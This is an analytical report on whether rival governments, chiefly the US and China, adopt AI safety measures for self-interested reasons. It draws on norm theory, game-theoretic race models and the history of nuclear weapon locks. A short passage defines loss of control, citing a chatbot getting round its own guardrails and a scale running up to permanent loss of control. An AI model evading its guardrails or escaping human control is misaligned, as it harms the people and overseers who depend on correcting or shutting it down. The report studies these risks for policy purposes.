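# Do rival governments adopt AI safety measures for their own domestic reasons?

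## What does it mean for AI safety to spread through self-interest?

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government sees the technology as central to its contest with the other. AI safety is the effort to keep such systems from causing harm through malfunction or misuse. A government that insists on safety may have to pay for tests, delay a product or forbid a military use, and it cannot be sure that its rival will do the same. One response is to seek an agreement that binds both governments, and another is to ask which safety measures each would adopt anyway for its own reasons.

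Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a policy based on governments' domestic reasons for adopting safety measures. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government keeps developing AI but also acts to reduce the risks, whatever the other government does, because it believes its own national security requires this. Leaders within each country make the most important decisions, based on a cold calculation of national and political interest. Binding agreements between the two countries would be a bonus.

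Sheehan thinks the United States and China probably can't reach enforceable mutual agreements on AI safety for now. He also argues that it matters more for both countries to get better at building AI safely than for them to do the same things, because even the leading AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. A treaty written today would have to fix in law methods that researchers are still working out. Sheehan is also wary of bargaining over safety measures. If China offered to do more in exchange for looser American controls on chip exports, he expects that it would do the work half-heartedly and that this would not be enough to solve a hard and changing problem.

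This is a policy essay, and its evidence is thin in places. Its best evidence is that Chinese regulators have issued the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules over four years, though no treaty obliged them to. This is good evidence that a government in a race will regulate, but much weaker evidence that the same motives will lead it to address the most dangerous risks. Sheehan acknowledges that the approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. The opposite expectation is a "race to the bottom", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as competition that drives actors to cut safety precautions step by step to gain an advantage. The next section uses game theory to examine when each outcome is likely.

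### Safety, alignment and control

From here on, a safety measure means any rule, test, design feature or procedure meant to lower the chance or the harm of AI failure or misuse. Examples include testing a model before release for the ability to help design a pathogen, and requiring a human to approve a missile launch. Unilateral adoption means taking such a measure without an agreement and without waiting for the rival. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year will probably not qualify next year.

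Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or operators intend. Whose intentions those are is a separate question, and much of the confusion about China comes from conflating the two. Bengio and colleagues note in their glossary that the word can refer to the intentions and values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn better ratings. The method works whatever the raters prefer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, observes that developers can use it to instil freedom and equality or, just as well, the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

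A chatbot that reliably declines to criticise the Party is therefore well aligned with its developers and their regulators, even if many of its users would prefer a franker one. An aligned system can also be harmful, such as a program that attacks power grids exactly as its operators intend. Two governments with opposed values can want the same alignment techniques, so the fact that both adopt them does not show that their values have moved closer.

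Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Practitioners disagree about which events count. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public sources, an AI policy practitioner complains that the term remains "poorly defined to date"; on a loose reading, it includes a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. The study also describes a scale from the research group Apollo Research. It runs from "deviation", where the harm is too small to have national consequences, through "bounded" loss of control, where the damage is severe and difficult but possible to contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent.

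When an AI system misbehaves in a small way, the company or ministry responsible for it usually suffers first, so self-interest gives it a strong reason to fix the problem. The most severe failures would be permanent and would harm everyone, including people in countries that had no say in building the system. A government that counts only its own losses will ignore most of that harm.

### Copying a practice without accepting a norm

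A practice is something actors do, and it is a norm if they also regard it as required of them. The standard account in political science, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. It says that norms are special because they have a quality of "oughtness". People who break a norm meet disapproval, while people who keep it meet praise, or no reaction once everyone takes the norm for granted.

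Finnemore and Sikkink insist on distinguishing norms from behaviour, because otherwise nobody could ask whether norms change behaviour. In their example, the United States kept using land mines in South Korea but also kept explaining why it had to. It would have had no need to explain without an emerging norm against land mines, so its explanations are evidence that the norm existed even though its behaviour had not changed.

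Suppose a Chinese laboratory adopts an American company's test for whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, because an outbreak in Shanghai would kill people there. The laboratory can copy the test without believing that all laboratories ought to run it, disapproving of those that don't, or sharing any moral premise with the company that invented it. This makes it easy for even enemies to copy each other's practices. But a laboratory that tests only for its own benefit will stop when the test no longer seems worth running. An outside observer also can't tell from the test alone whether the laboratory runs it out of self-interest or moral conviction.

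### The other routes: persuasion and treaty

If self-interest does not spread AI safety, persuasion might. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how a norm spreads in a "life cycle" of three stages. In the first, individuals called norm entrepreneurs, working through some organisation, try to persuade governments to see an accepted practice as wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, did this on behalf of the wounded and medical staff in war, and helped found what became the Red Cross. The second stage begins at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. It then "cascades" as other states adopt it quickly, often with no domestic campaign for it, because they want to gain legitimacy, conform or be well thought of. In the last stage, which many norms never reach, governments internalise the norm and stop debating it.

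It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel land mines grew much faster, from about 60 states in May 1997 to the 124 that Finnemore and Sikkink count behind the treaty that December. In both cases the tipping point came at roughly a third of the world's states. Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis and admit that nobody has a theory of why norms reach a tipping point when they do.

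The number of states that adopt a norm is a poor guide to whether it will work for frontier AI. Finnemore and Sikkink call some states "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The land-mine ban spread rapidly although the United States refused to join, and it still prevented injuries elsewhere. But if 120 governments adopted a norm on frontier models and Washington and Beijing ignored it, it would have little effect on those models. Advocates would have to persuade the two governments least inclined to accept moral instruction from each other.

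Persuasion and self-interest overlap, however. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many norm entrepreneurs succeed by changing what people take their interests to be. The Red Cross, for example, had to convince commanders that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning. They also cite a study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and then to staff them with like-minded ecologists. AI researchers do something similar when they convince their own officials that a dangerous model endangers the state. If the government then acts out of self-interest, it does so partly because the researchers changed its view of what its interests are.

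Under a binding treaty, each state accepts a limit because the others accept it too, so each needs a way to check on the others. Treaties have advantages that persuasion and self-interest lack. Finnemore and Sikkink note that writing a norm into international rules settles what counts as a violation and gives states a procedure for punishing one together, as they did with the near-universal sanctions on Iraq over biological and chemical weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Sheehan mentions a non-proliferation treaty for AI as one of the more ambitious proposals. Safety in parallel requires far less of governments, but it leaves them with no obligations to each other.

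### Three domestic interests

Self-interest alone is too broad an explanation, because one can find an interest behind almost any decision after the fact. In the following sections, we therefore look for three specific interests that a government would have even if it cared nothing for foreigners.

Regime control is a ruling group's ability to keep power, including its control of information and of the armed forces. China's early AI rules are the plainest case. Sheehan writes that they focused on how AI created and spread information online, so that the technology would not disrupt the information controls already in place. (Regime control has nothing to do with "loss of control" in the sense above, although a ruling party may well fear both.)

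Military reliability means that weapons work when ordered and do nothing otherwise, which commanders want for their own reasons. The classic example of a safeguard that provides it is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorisation. The lock serves commanders because they don't really control their missiles unless they can be certain who is able to fire them.

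Accident avoidance is a government's desire to protect its own population, economy and infrastructure. Rules that require companies to report incidents to the authorities directly serve this aim. RAND found in January 2025 that all three of the AI regulations then in force in China contained some form of incident reporting requirement. However, definitions of "incident" vary, and a regulator may be as concerned about a banned slogan as about a failed control system.

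One measure can serve several of these interests. A PAL, for example, also guards against an accidental launch, and RAND treats it mainly as a safeguard of that kind. A measure can also serve one interest without serving another. A filter that removes political criticism protects the Party but doesn't stop a model from helping someone develop a pathogen. The two countries also weigh these interests differently. Sheehan wants Americans to learn from China's regulatory system, but warns that much of it conflicts with American values on free speech and on the state's power over private companies.

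### Who decides in China

In China, the Communist Party leads and assigns administration to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*. Party and government hierarchies run side by side down to small towns, and at each level the Party's leader outranks the government's. A provincial Party secretary, for example, outranks the governor. Xi Jinping's power likewise rests on his position as the Party's General Secretary, which he has held since 2012. The presidency, which he has held since 2013, carries only limited responsibilities (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

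The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content and public AI services. It issues rules and fines as a state agency, and it is also closely integrated into the Party. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, traces this relationship. The CAC's predecessor grew out of the Party's propaganda system in 2011, with a mission to clean up the internet and manage online news. Since 2018, official documents have listed the CAC among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee, as one institution with both a Party name and a state name. In 2022 its director was also a deputy director of the Central Propaganda Department. Laws passed from 2016 onwards added cybersecurity, data security and privacy to its work. Much of China's civilian AI safety policy therefore goes through an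 office that began as a censor, which partly explains why its AI rules started with speech.

The People's Liberation Army, or PLA, answers to the Party too. The Central Military Commission, which Xi has chaired since 2012, oversees it and also exists as a state body of the same name. On 28 August 2026, China removed two generals from the state commission, Zhang Youxia, its second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli, after investigations into suspected violations of discipline and law. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that this left two active members of the original seven, one of them Xi. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that there were still two in early November, after 33 further expulsions from the Party. For a leadership in this position, a reliable military must be loyal and have equipment that works,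 and these two requirements may lead to different choices about AI.

### Each is the other's rival

In this report, "the rival" means China when the subject is Washington and the United States when the subject is Beijing. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* reports that American officials restricted access to advanced models partly because they suspected that entities in China could use them to attack critical US infrastructure. China's leaders have much the same fear about American use of such models against Chinese networks. Chinese companies have usually let anyone download their models, but China's leaders are moving towards requiring that the most capable ones stay closed and available only to approved users.

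Both governments are thus tightening control over their strongest models at about the same time, without any agreement between them. This is a small instance of what Sheehan describes, though an awkward one, because the danger each has in mind is the other. Suspicion also affects how each receives the other's advice. As a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review argues, Chinese officials already accept that the risks are serious but need persuading that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back.

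## When does a state gain by adopting safety alone?

A government that cares nothing for foreigners and has signed no treaty may still want a safety measure. It gains by adopting one alone if

(believed fall in accident probability) × (harm) × (share of harm that falls at home) > direct cost + race cost

The left side is the loss the government expects to avoid. A test that cuts the chance of a disaster from 5% to 3% lowers it by 2 percentage points, or 0.02. Harm is the total loss if the accident happens. The share that falls at home depends on the kind of accident. A missile that explodes in its silo hurts almost nobody abroad, while a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory may soon cross borders. The rest, called spillover harm, falls on people outside the state, and a purely self-interested government ignores it.

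The direct cost of a safety measure includes testers' salaries, equipment and the revenue a company forgoes while its product waits for approval. The state may also expect to lose some of its advantage over a rival by taking the measure. Six weeks of extra testing require the same salaries whether or not anyone else is building a similar system, but they reduce the state's advantage only if a rival can use that time to get ahead.

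### Rulers' beliefs and rulers' losses

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when states would halt work on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field). It points out that governments act on what they believe about a danger. Officials can respond strongly to an imaginary risk, but they can't respond to a real one that none of them has heard of.

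A state's beliefs about its rival matter too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boast in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up, but by the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had built 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

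Rulers weigh their own losses, which may differ from the nation's. Roussel and colleagues model each state as a single rational actor but concede that real policy emerges from "nested games" among the people inside it. An American administration facing an election may prefer a quick success to protection against a danger that would arrive after it has left office. A leadership that controls the press may lose little from an industrial accident that its censors can hide, but much more from a chatbot that ridicules it in public.

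### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident would do 1,000 units of harm, 60% of it at home and 40% to the rival. A safety measure cuts the probability of the accident by 2 percentage points and has a direct cost of 5 units. The home benefit is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 12 units, which is more than 5, so the state adopts the measure. If the measure also delays the system, and the state expects to lose 9 units of advantage to its rival as a result, the direct cost and the lost advantage add up to 14 units. That is more than the benefit of 12, so the state declines.

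Rulers who doubt the danger may decline the measure even without a race. If they believe it cuts the risk by only 0.5 points, they expect a benefit of 3, which is less than the direct cost. They also decline if they believe the true figure but expect to suffer only a third of the national loss themselves, which makes the measure worth only 4 to them. A treaty would do little about either problem, since the rival isn't the obstacle. Better evidence might persuade rulers who doubt the danger, but those who expect to escape the damage would have to be held accountable for more of it.

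Spillover harm alone can also prevent adoption. If the direct cost were 15, the state would not adopt the measure even with accurate beliefs and no race, although adopting it would save the two countries a total of 20.

### Two states deciding at once

Suppose the rival is identical and faces the same choice. Each state's measure makes its own systems safer, which saves it 12 and saves the other state 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.4 = 8. If both adopt, each pays 5 for its measure and gets 12 + 8 − 5 = 15. Neither falls behind in the race, because both slow down equally. If only one adopts, it also loses 9 by falling behind, so it gets 12 − 5 − 9 = −2. The other gets 8 from the adopter's measure and 9 from its lead, for a total of 17. If neither adopts, each gets 0. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff.

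| | State B adopts | State B declines |
|---|---|---|
| State A adopts | 15, 15 | −2, 17 |
| State A declines | 17, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by declining whether B adopts (17 rather than 15) or declines (0 rather than −2). B reasons in the same way, so both decline and get 0, although both could have had 15 by adopting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

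The dilemma depends on how much a state loses in the race by adopting the measure alone. Leaving that loss aside, the adopter nets 12 − 5 = 7, so a state gains by adopting alone whenever it loses less than 7 in the race. If it loses 6, it gets 1 and its rival gets 14. The adopter may resent its rival's free ride, but it would get 0 without the measure.

People who follow the US–China contest disagree about how much a state loses in the race if safety measures slow it down. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan said that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real. But he doubted that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage", and said that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. He contrasted this with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that it's all over if America loses AI to China. An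 official who agrees with Bessent will reject almost any measure that causes delay, while one who agrees with Sheehan can accept some delay.

So far, a state has gained as much from leading as it loses from lagging. Suppose instead that it gains only 4 from leading but still loses 9 from lagging. A state that declines while its rival adopts now gets 8 + 4 = 12, which is less than the 15 it would get by adopting too. A state that adopts alone still gets −2. Each state therefore adopts if it expects the other to adopt, and declines if it doesn't. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. If the rival is 40% likely to adopt, both choices have an expected value of 4.8, so a state should adopt if it thinks the probability is higher than that.

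If leading is worth 9 and lagging reduces a state's payoff by only 4, each state would adopt alone, for a payoff of 3, but would prefer that the other do so instead, as in the game of chicken. The same two governments can also face different games in different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts.

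### Which game is the race to advanced AI?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition that separates the two games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking in place of people. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

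(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game if c is larger than the left side. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, for instance, the left side is 18, so a shared cost of 10 produces a dilemma and a cost of 25 produces an assurance game.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, because each country then has something to lose if the other retaliates. But a country can retaliate only if it can detect that its rival has sped up.

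This model rules out unilateral adoption by assuming that if even one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm c when AGI arrives. A country that holds back alone therefore reduces its chance of winning and prevents no harm. The assumption is reasonable for a single catastrophe that either side could cause, but it poorly describes drone crashes or hospital software failures, where a state's own precautions reduce its own accidents whatever its rival does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if acceleration by both countries were more dangerous than acceleration by one.

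*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk must be for the dilemma to disappear. If winning brings benefit W and a catastrophe does harm D, a country that builds superintelligence while its rival pauses breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is W/(W + D). Above that probability, it would rather pause as long as its rival does too. The break-even probability is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. The author assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, but adds in a comment that if the loser's system can too, both countries may prefer to pause at high risk even without an assurance that the other will.

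Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the contest a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the belief that most often motivates a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also makes the race more dangerous. A rival that expects to be defeated this way has a reason to start a war before that happens, and rushing makes loss of control more likely.

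Roussel and colleagues calculate when a state should pause even if its rival races. They assume that a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, that a pausing winner has none, and that pausing reduces the chance of winning. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, each state should pause as long as the other does. If it is at least 8.9 times as bad, each should pause even if the other races. If the uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. When the states are unequally capable, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

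A state that pauses in this model can still win, so the model fits slow and perfectly safe development better than it fits a ban. The conclusion that a moratorium may be closer than people think also rests on weak evidence. That evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls, and the safety summits and institutes that governments have set up since 2023, none of which measures how rulers weigh a catastrophe against a victory. Two members of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

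### Models in which states choose how much safety to give up

Governments can usually take more or fewer precautions, and how far each precaution sets them back in the race depends on what the rival is doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice, which later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

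A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, where e is its enmity towards the others. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which has probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ/(en) is above 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, it is zero.

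More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can raise the chance of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, that chance is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add "decisiveness", which is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In their model, public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take fewer precautions, because each state's caution protects it less while the other's tests remain dangerous.

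The paper illustrates decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates converged and success looked likely, the American programme became larger, more secretive and less careful. If this is typical, race cost is lowest early in a technology's life, when governments know least about its dangers. But the historical cases illustrate the model without testing it. The comparison of information and capability gaps, for example, uses only one case for each combination.

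Being behind can make a state either more or less cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support for the dangerous case. Participants who were behind in a simple race game chose unsafe development more often than others, though participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A government has advisers and much more at stake, so the human tendency to take risks when behind may or may not affect national policy.

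Caution is less attractive when it means falling behind rivals, and when others bear part of the harm from going fast. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three AI companies share the risk of a catastrophe, but each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and one that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the main scenario, the companies get through the critical period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. If there is no prize for speed but each company still ignores the harm to the others, the risk is 12%.

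On this calculation, the race explains about 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. But if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33% even while the companies still race, and the race then explains only 39% of the difference. The two causes multiply each other, so the share each one explains depends on which is removed first. The inputs are also assumptions. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the speed the scenario requires.

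Two other results concern unilateral adoption. First, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies, which is the central difficulty in the 2026 dispute over slowing frontier development. Second, companies race faster when safety research improves. A 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept their original speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

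Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without a common rule. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. If the danger is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, and if it is high, only keeping pace is stable. Restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, whose governments have more to hide from each other than most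 firms do.

When there are many competitors, they may not hold back even if the danger is high. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that beyond a certain number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### When safety improves performance

In all these models safety slows a competitor down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which rivals reduce alignment to the minimum, but only if alignment slows the growth of capability. The argument's formula for national security includes only the two sides' capabilities, not accidents, so a state that pauses alone is bound to lose.

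Some safety measures improve performance, so their race cost is negative. A drone that reliably follows orders is a better weapon, and customers will pay more for software that doesn't make up answers. If the measure in the worked example brought an advantage of 3, its net cost would be 2, and even rulers who expected a benefit of only 3 would adopt it. Such measures should spread easily between rivals.

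Safety measures that a state adopts for its own benefit may not address the worst dangers. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe note that the design that gives a weapon the greatest competitive advantage may reduce some shared risks, while reducing others would still mean giving up some of that advantage. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and less erratic, but may also make it more useful to someone who wants to develop a pathogen.

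Slower development can also have other benefits. Abraham and colleagues suggest that haste could cause small accidents and a public backlash that makes the leader lose momentum. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay a release to learn from their rivals' experiments. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power could also help if using more of it improves safety faster than performance. Otherwise, it may make a race more dangerous.

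### How a measure spreads from one government to another

Two governments may adopt the same safeguard independently because each has had the same kind of accident. Political scientists call the spread of a policy diffusion only when one government's choice affects another's. *Transnational diffusion*, a review by Fabrizio Gilardi, describes such spread as "a consequence of interdependence". Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, identify four mechanisms of diffusion: learning, competition, emulation and coercion. They developed the list to explain the spread of liberal economic and political policies, but it applies equally well to safety measures.

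Learning means that officials use their own or other governments' experience to judge what works. An accident abroad might convince the rulers in the worked example that the measure cuts the risk by 2 points rather than 0.5, which would raise its value to them from 3 to 12. They would still be acting out of self-interest, because their estimate would have changed but not their goals.

When countries compete, a rival's policy changes what a government can gain from its own policy. If foreign hospitals start to buy only certified AI systems and the rival certifies its products, the government has a commercial reason to certify its own. It is still acting out of self-interest, but competition can just as easily weaken safety rules, as when one country drops a test and the other follows to avoid falling behind.

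Emulation is copying what similar or admired actors do because it seems appropriate. *Diffusion Across International Organizations* notes that emulation can bring an organisation legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival. A government that copies a rule to look responsible is following a norm, much like the states that join Finnemore and Sikkink's norm cascade, so this doesn't count as self-interest in the sense used here. If a reputation for responsibility brings in investment, the case is closer to competition.

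Coercion, in which a more powerful state or institution uses threats or rewards, doesn't count as a domestic reason either. The weaker government considers its own interest when it gives way, but that interest comes from the outside pressure and disappears when the pressure stops.

### Four tests of self-interested adoption

Officials rarely admit that they adopted a rule to please or impress foreigners, but four tests help an observer infer their motive from what they do.

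To count as adopted alone, a safety measure should have come without an agreement or foreign pressure. The locks that nuclear rivals put on their own weapons are a useful case because they meet this condition. Timing is also a clue, because a rule that appears just before a summit may be a bargaining chip.

The measure should also involve expense, delay or a loss of military capability. Companies and armed forces will adopt a measure that benefits them in other ways even if they have no interest in preventing accidents, so its spread doesn't show whether they would adopt one with these drawbacks.

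The government must then enforce the safety measure. A rule with no inspectors or penalties takes little effort and may exist mainly for foreign readers, so checking for enforcement is the best way to avoid mistaking copying other states for self-interest. But enforcement is hard to observe from outside, especially in armed forces.

Finally, the state should keep its measure when the rival relaxes. With a race cost of 6, the state in the worked example keeps its measure whatever the rival does. A state in the assurance game drops its measure as soon as it expects the rival to do the same. Both states are self-interested, but only the first will keep its measure without coordination. This test is the most informative of the four and the hardest to apply, because the rival has to relax before anyone can see the result. A state that passes once may still drop its measure later if the technology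 becomes more valuable and the race cost rises from 6 to 8.

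## Why did nuclear rivals put locks on their own weapons?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of rival states making a dangerous technology safer while preparing to use it against each other. Every nuclear state wants its weapons always to fire when its leaders give the order and never to fire otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never problem, and they distinguish positive control, which ensures that an authorised order leads to a launch, from negative control, which prevents a launch without one. A study of the former Soviet arsenal by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, uses both terms.

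The two kinds of control conflict. Storing a bomb's parts in separate buildings makes it very hard to misuse, but guards may not be able to assemble it before enemy missiles arrive. A complete bomb on an aircraft at the end of a runway is ready in minutes, but a pilot who has lost his mind could use it too. When American civilians began to ask for locks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

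### What a lock does

Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described the first American PALs, or coded locks, in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Most bombs and longer-range warheads would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so they would temporarily get a combination lock over the arming-plug socket.

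A lock's protection depends on who has the number that opens it, so the same lock can leave the decision to use a weapon with a president or a captain. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the number, including the American custodian standing next to the weapon. Headquarters could also release it to that custodian in a crisis, making the weapon as ready to use as it was without a lock.

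A PAL guards against people who have a weapon but no authority to use it. It does much less to prevent accidental detonation, such as from an aircraft crash or a failed circuit. Engineers deal with that danger mainly through the design of the explosives and the arming circuits. The Pentagon official Marvin Stern, who thought in 1961 that accidental detonation had a "finite probability", proposed devices against both dangers. According to notes on declassified documents that OpEdNews reprinted, an electronic device might prevent both accidental and unauthorised detonation but was years away. A mechanical one would stop unauthorised people and add some safety, but it would not stop commanders in the field from using the weapon too early.

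### Allies, madmen and colonels

The United States began developing locks after members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised nuclear matters for Congress, toured NATO bases in late 1960. The law required the United States to keep custody of its weapons in Europe, but at a secret hearing two years later, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled their alarm that this had become "token custody" and that for practical purposes the allies had the weapons (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He feared that some allied governments might be unstable or infiltrated by communists, and that officers might seize the weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt". Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands, and the weapons laboratories began working on it.

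An allied army soon had a revolt of this kind, though it involved no American weapons. In April 1961, French generals in Algeria mutinied while France had a nuclear test under way in the Sahara. In a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons*, an edited volume on arsenals in political crises, Bruno Tertrais examines whether this was a "nuclear coup".

Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements in Europe "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted deliveries of weapons to the allies until plans for locks were in progress.

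Wiesner's memorandum lists four possible purposes for a lock: stopping a single psychotic individual, meeting the legal requirement of American control, preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or battle, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Wiesner thought that existing measures already partly achieved the first, and that the last would need weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tampered with them. All four purposes concern who controls the weapon rather than accidents such as fires or crashes. The White House bought the locks to make sure that its orders were obeyed, although they also made the world safer.

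On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest of the five programmes Wiesner had laid out. It covered all the nuclear weapons the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, including those of American units. Wiesner estimated that it would cost $23.4 million and be finished by August 1964.

No treaty required the locks, and Congress and the Pentagon discussed them in secret, so a wish to impress foreign governments can't explain the decision. But the reasons were not wholly domestic, because the weapons were on allied soil and part of the danger came from allied troops.

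### Why the armed services objected

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs reported that the custody of nuclear weapons needed no changes. The tone of their report disturbed John Pender, a State Department lawyer, because it gave him the impression that units in the field would fire their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the President. The lock was first called a "prescribed action link", but officials changed "prescribed" to "permissive" in the hope that the services would find it less restrictive.

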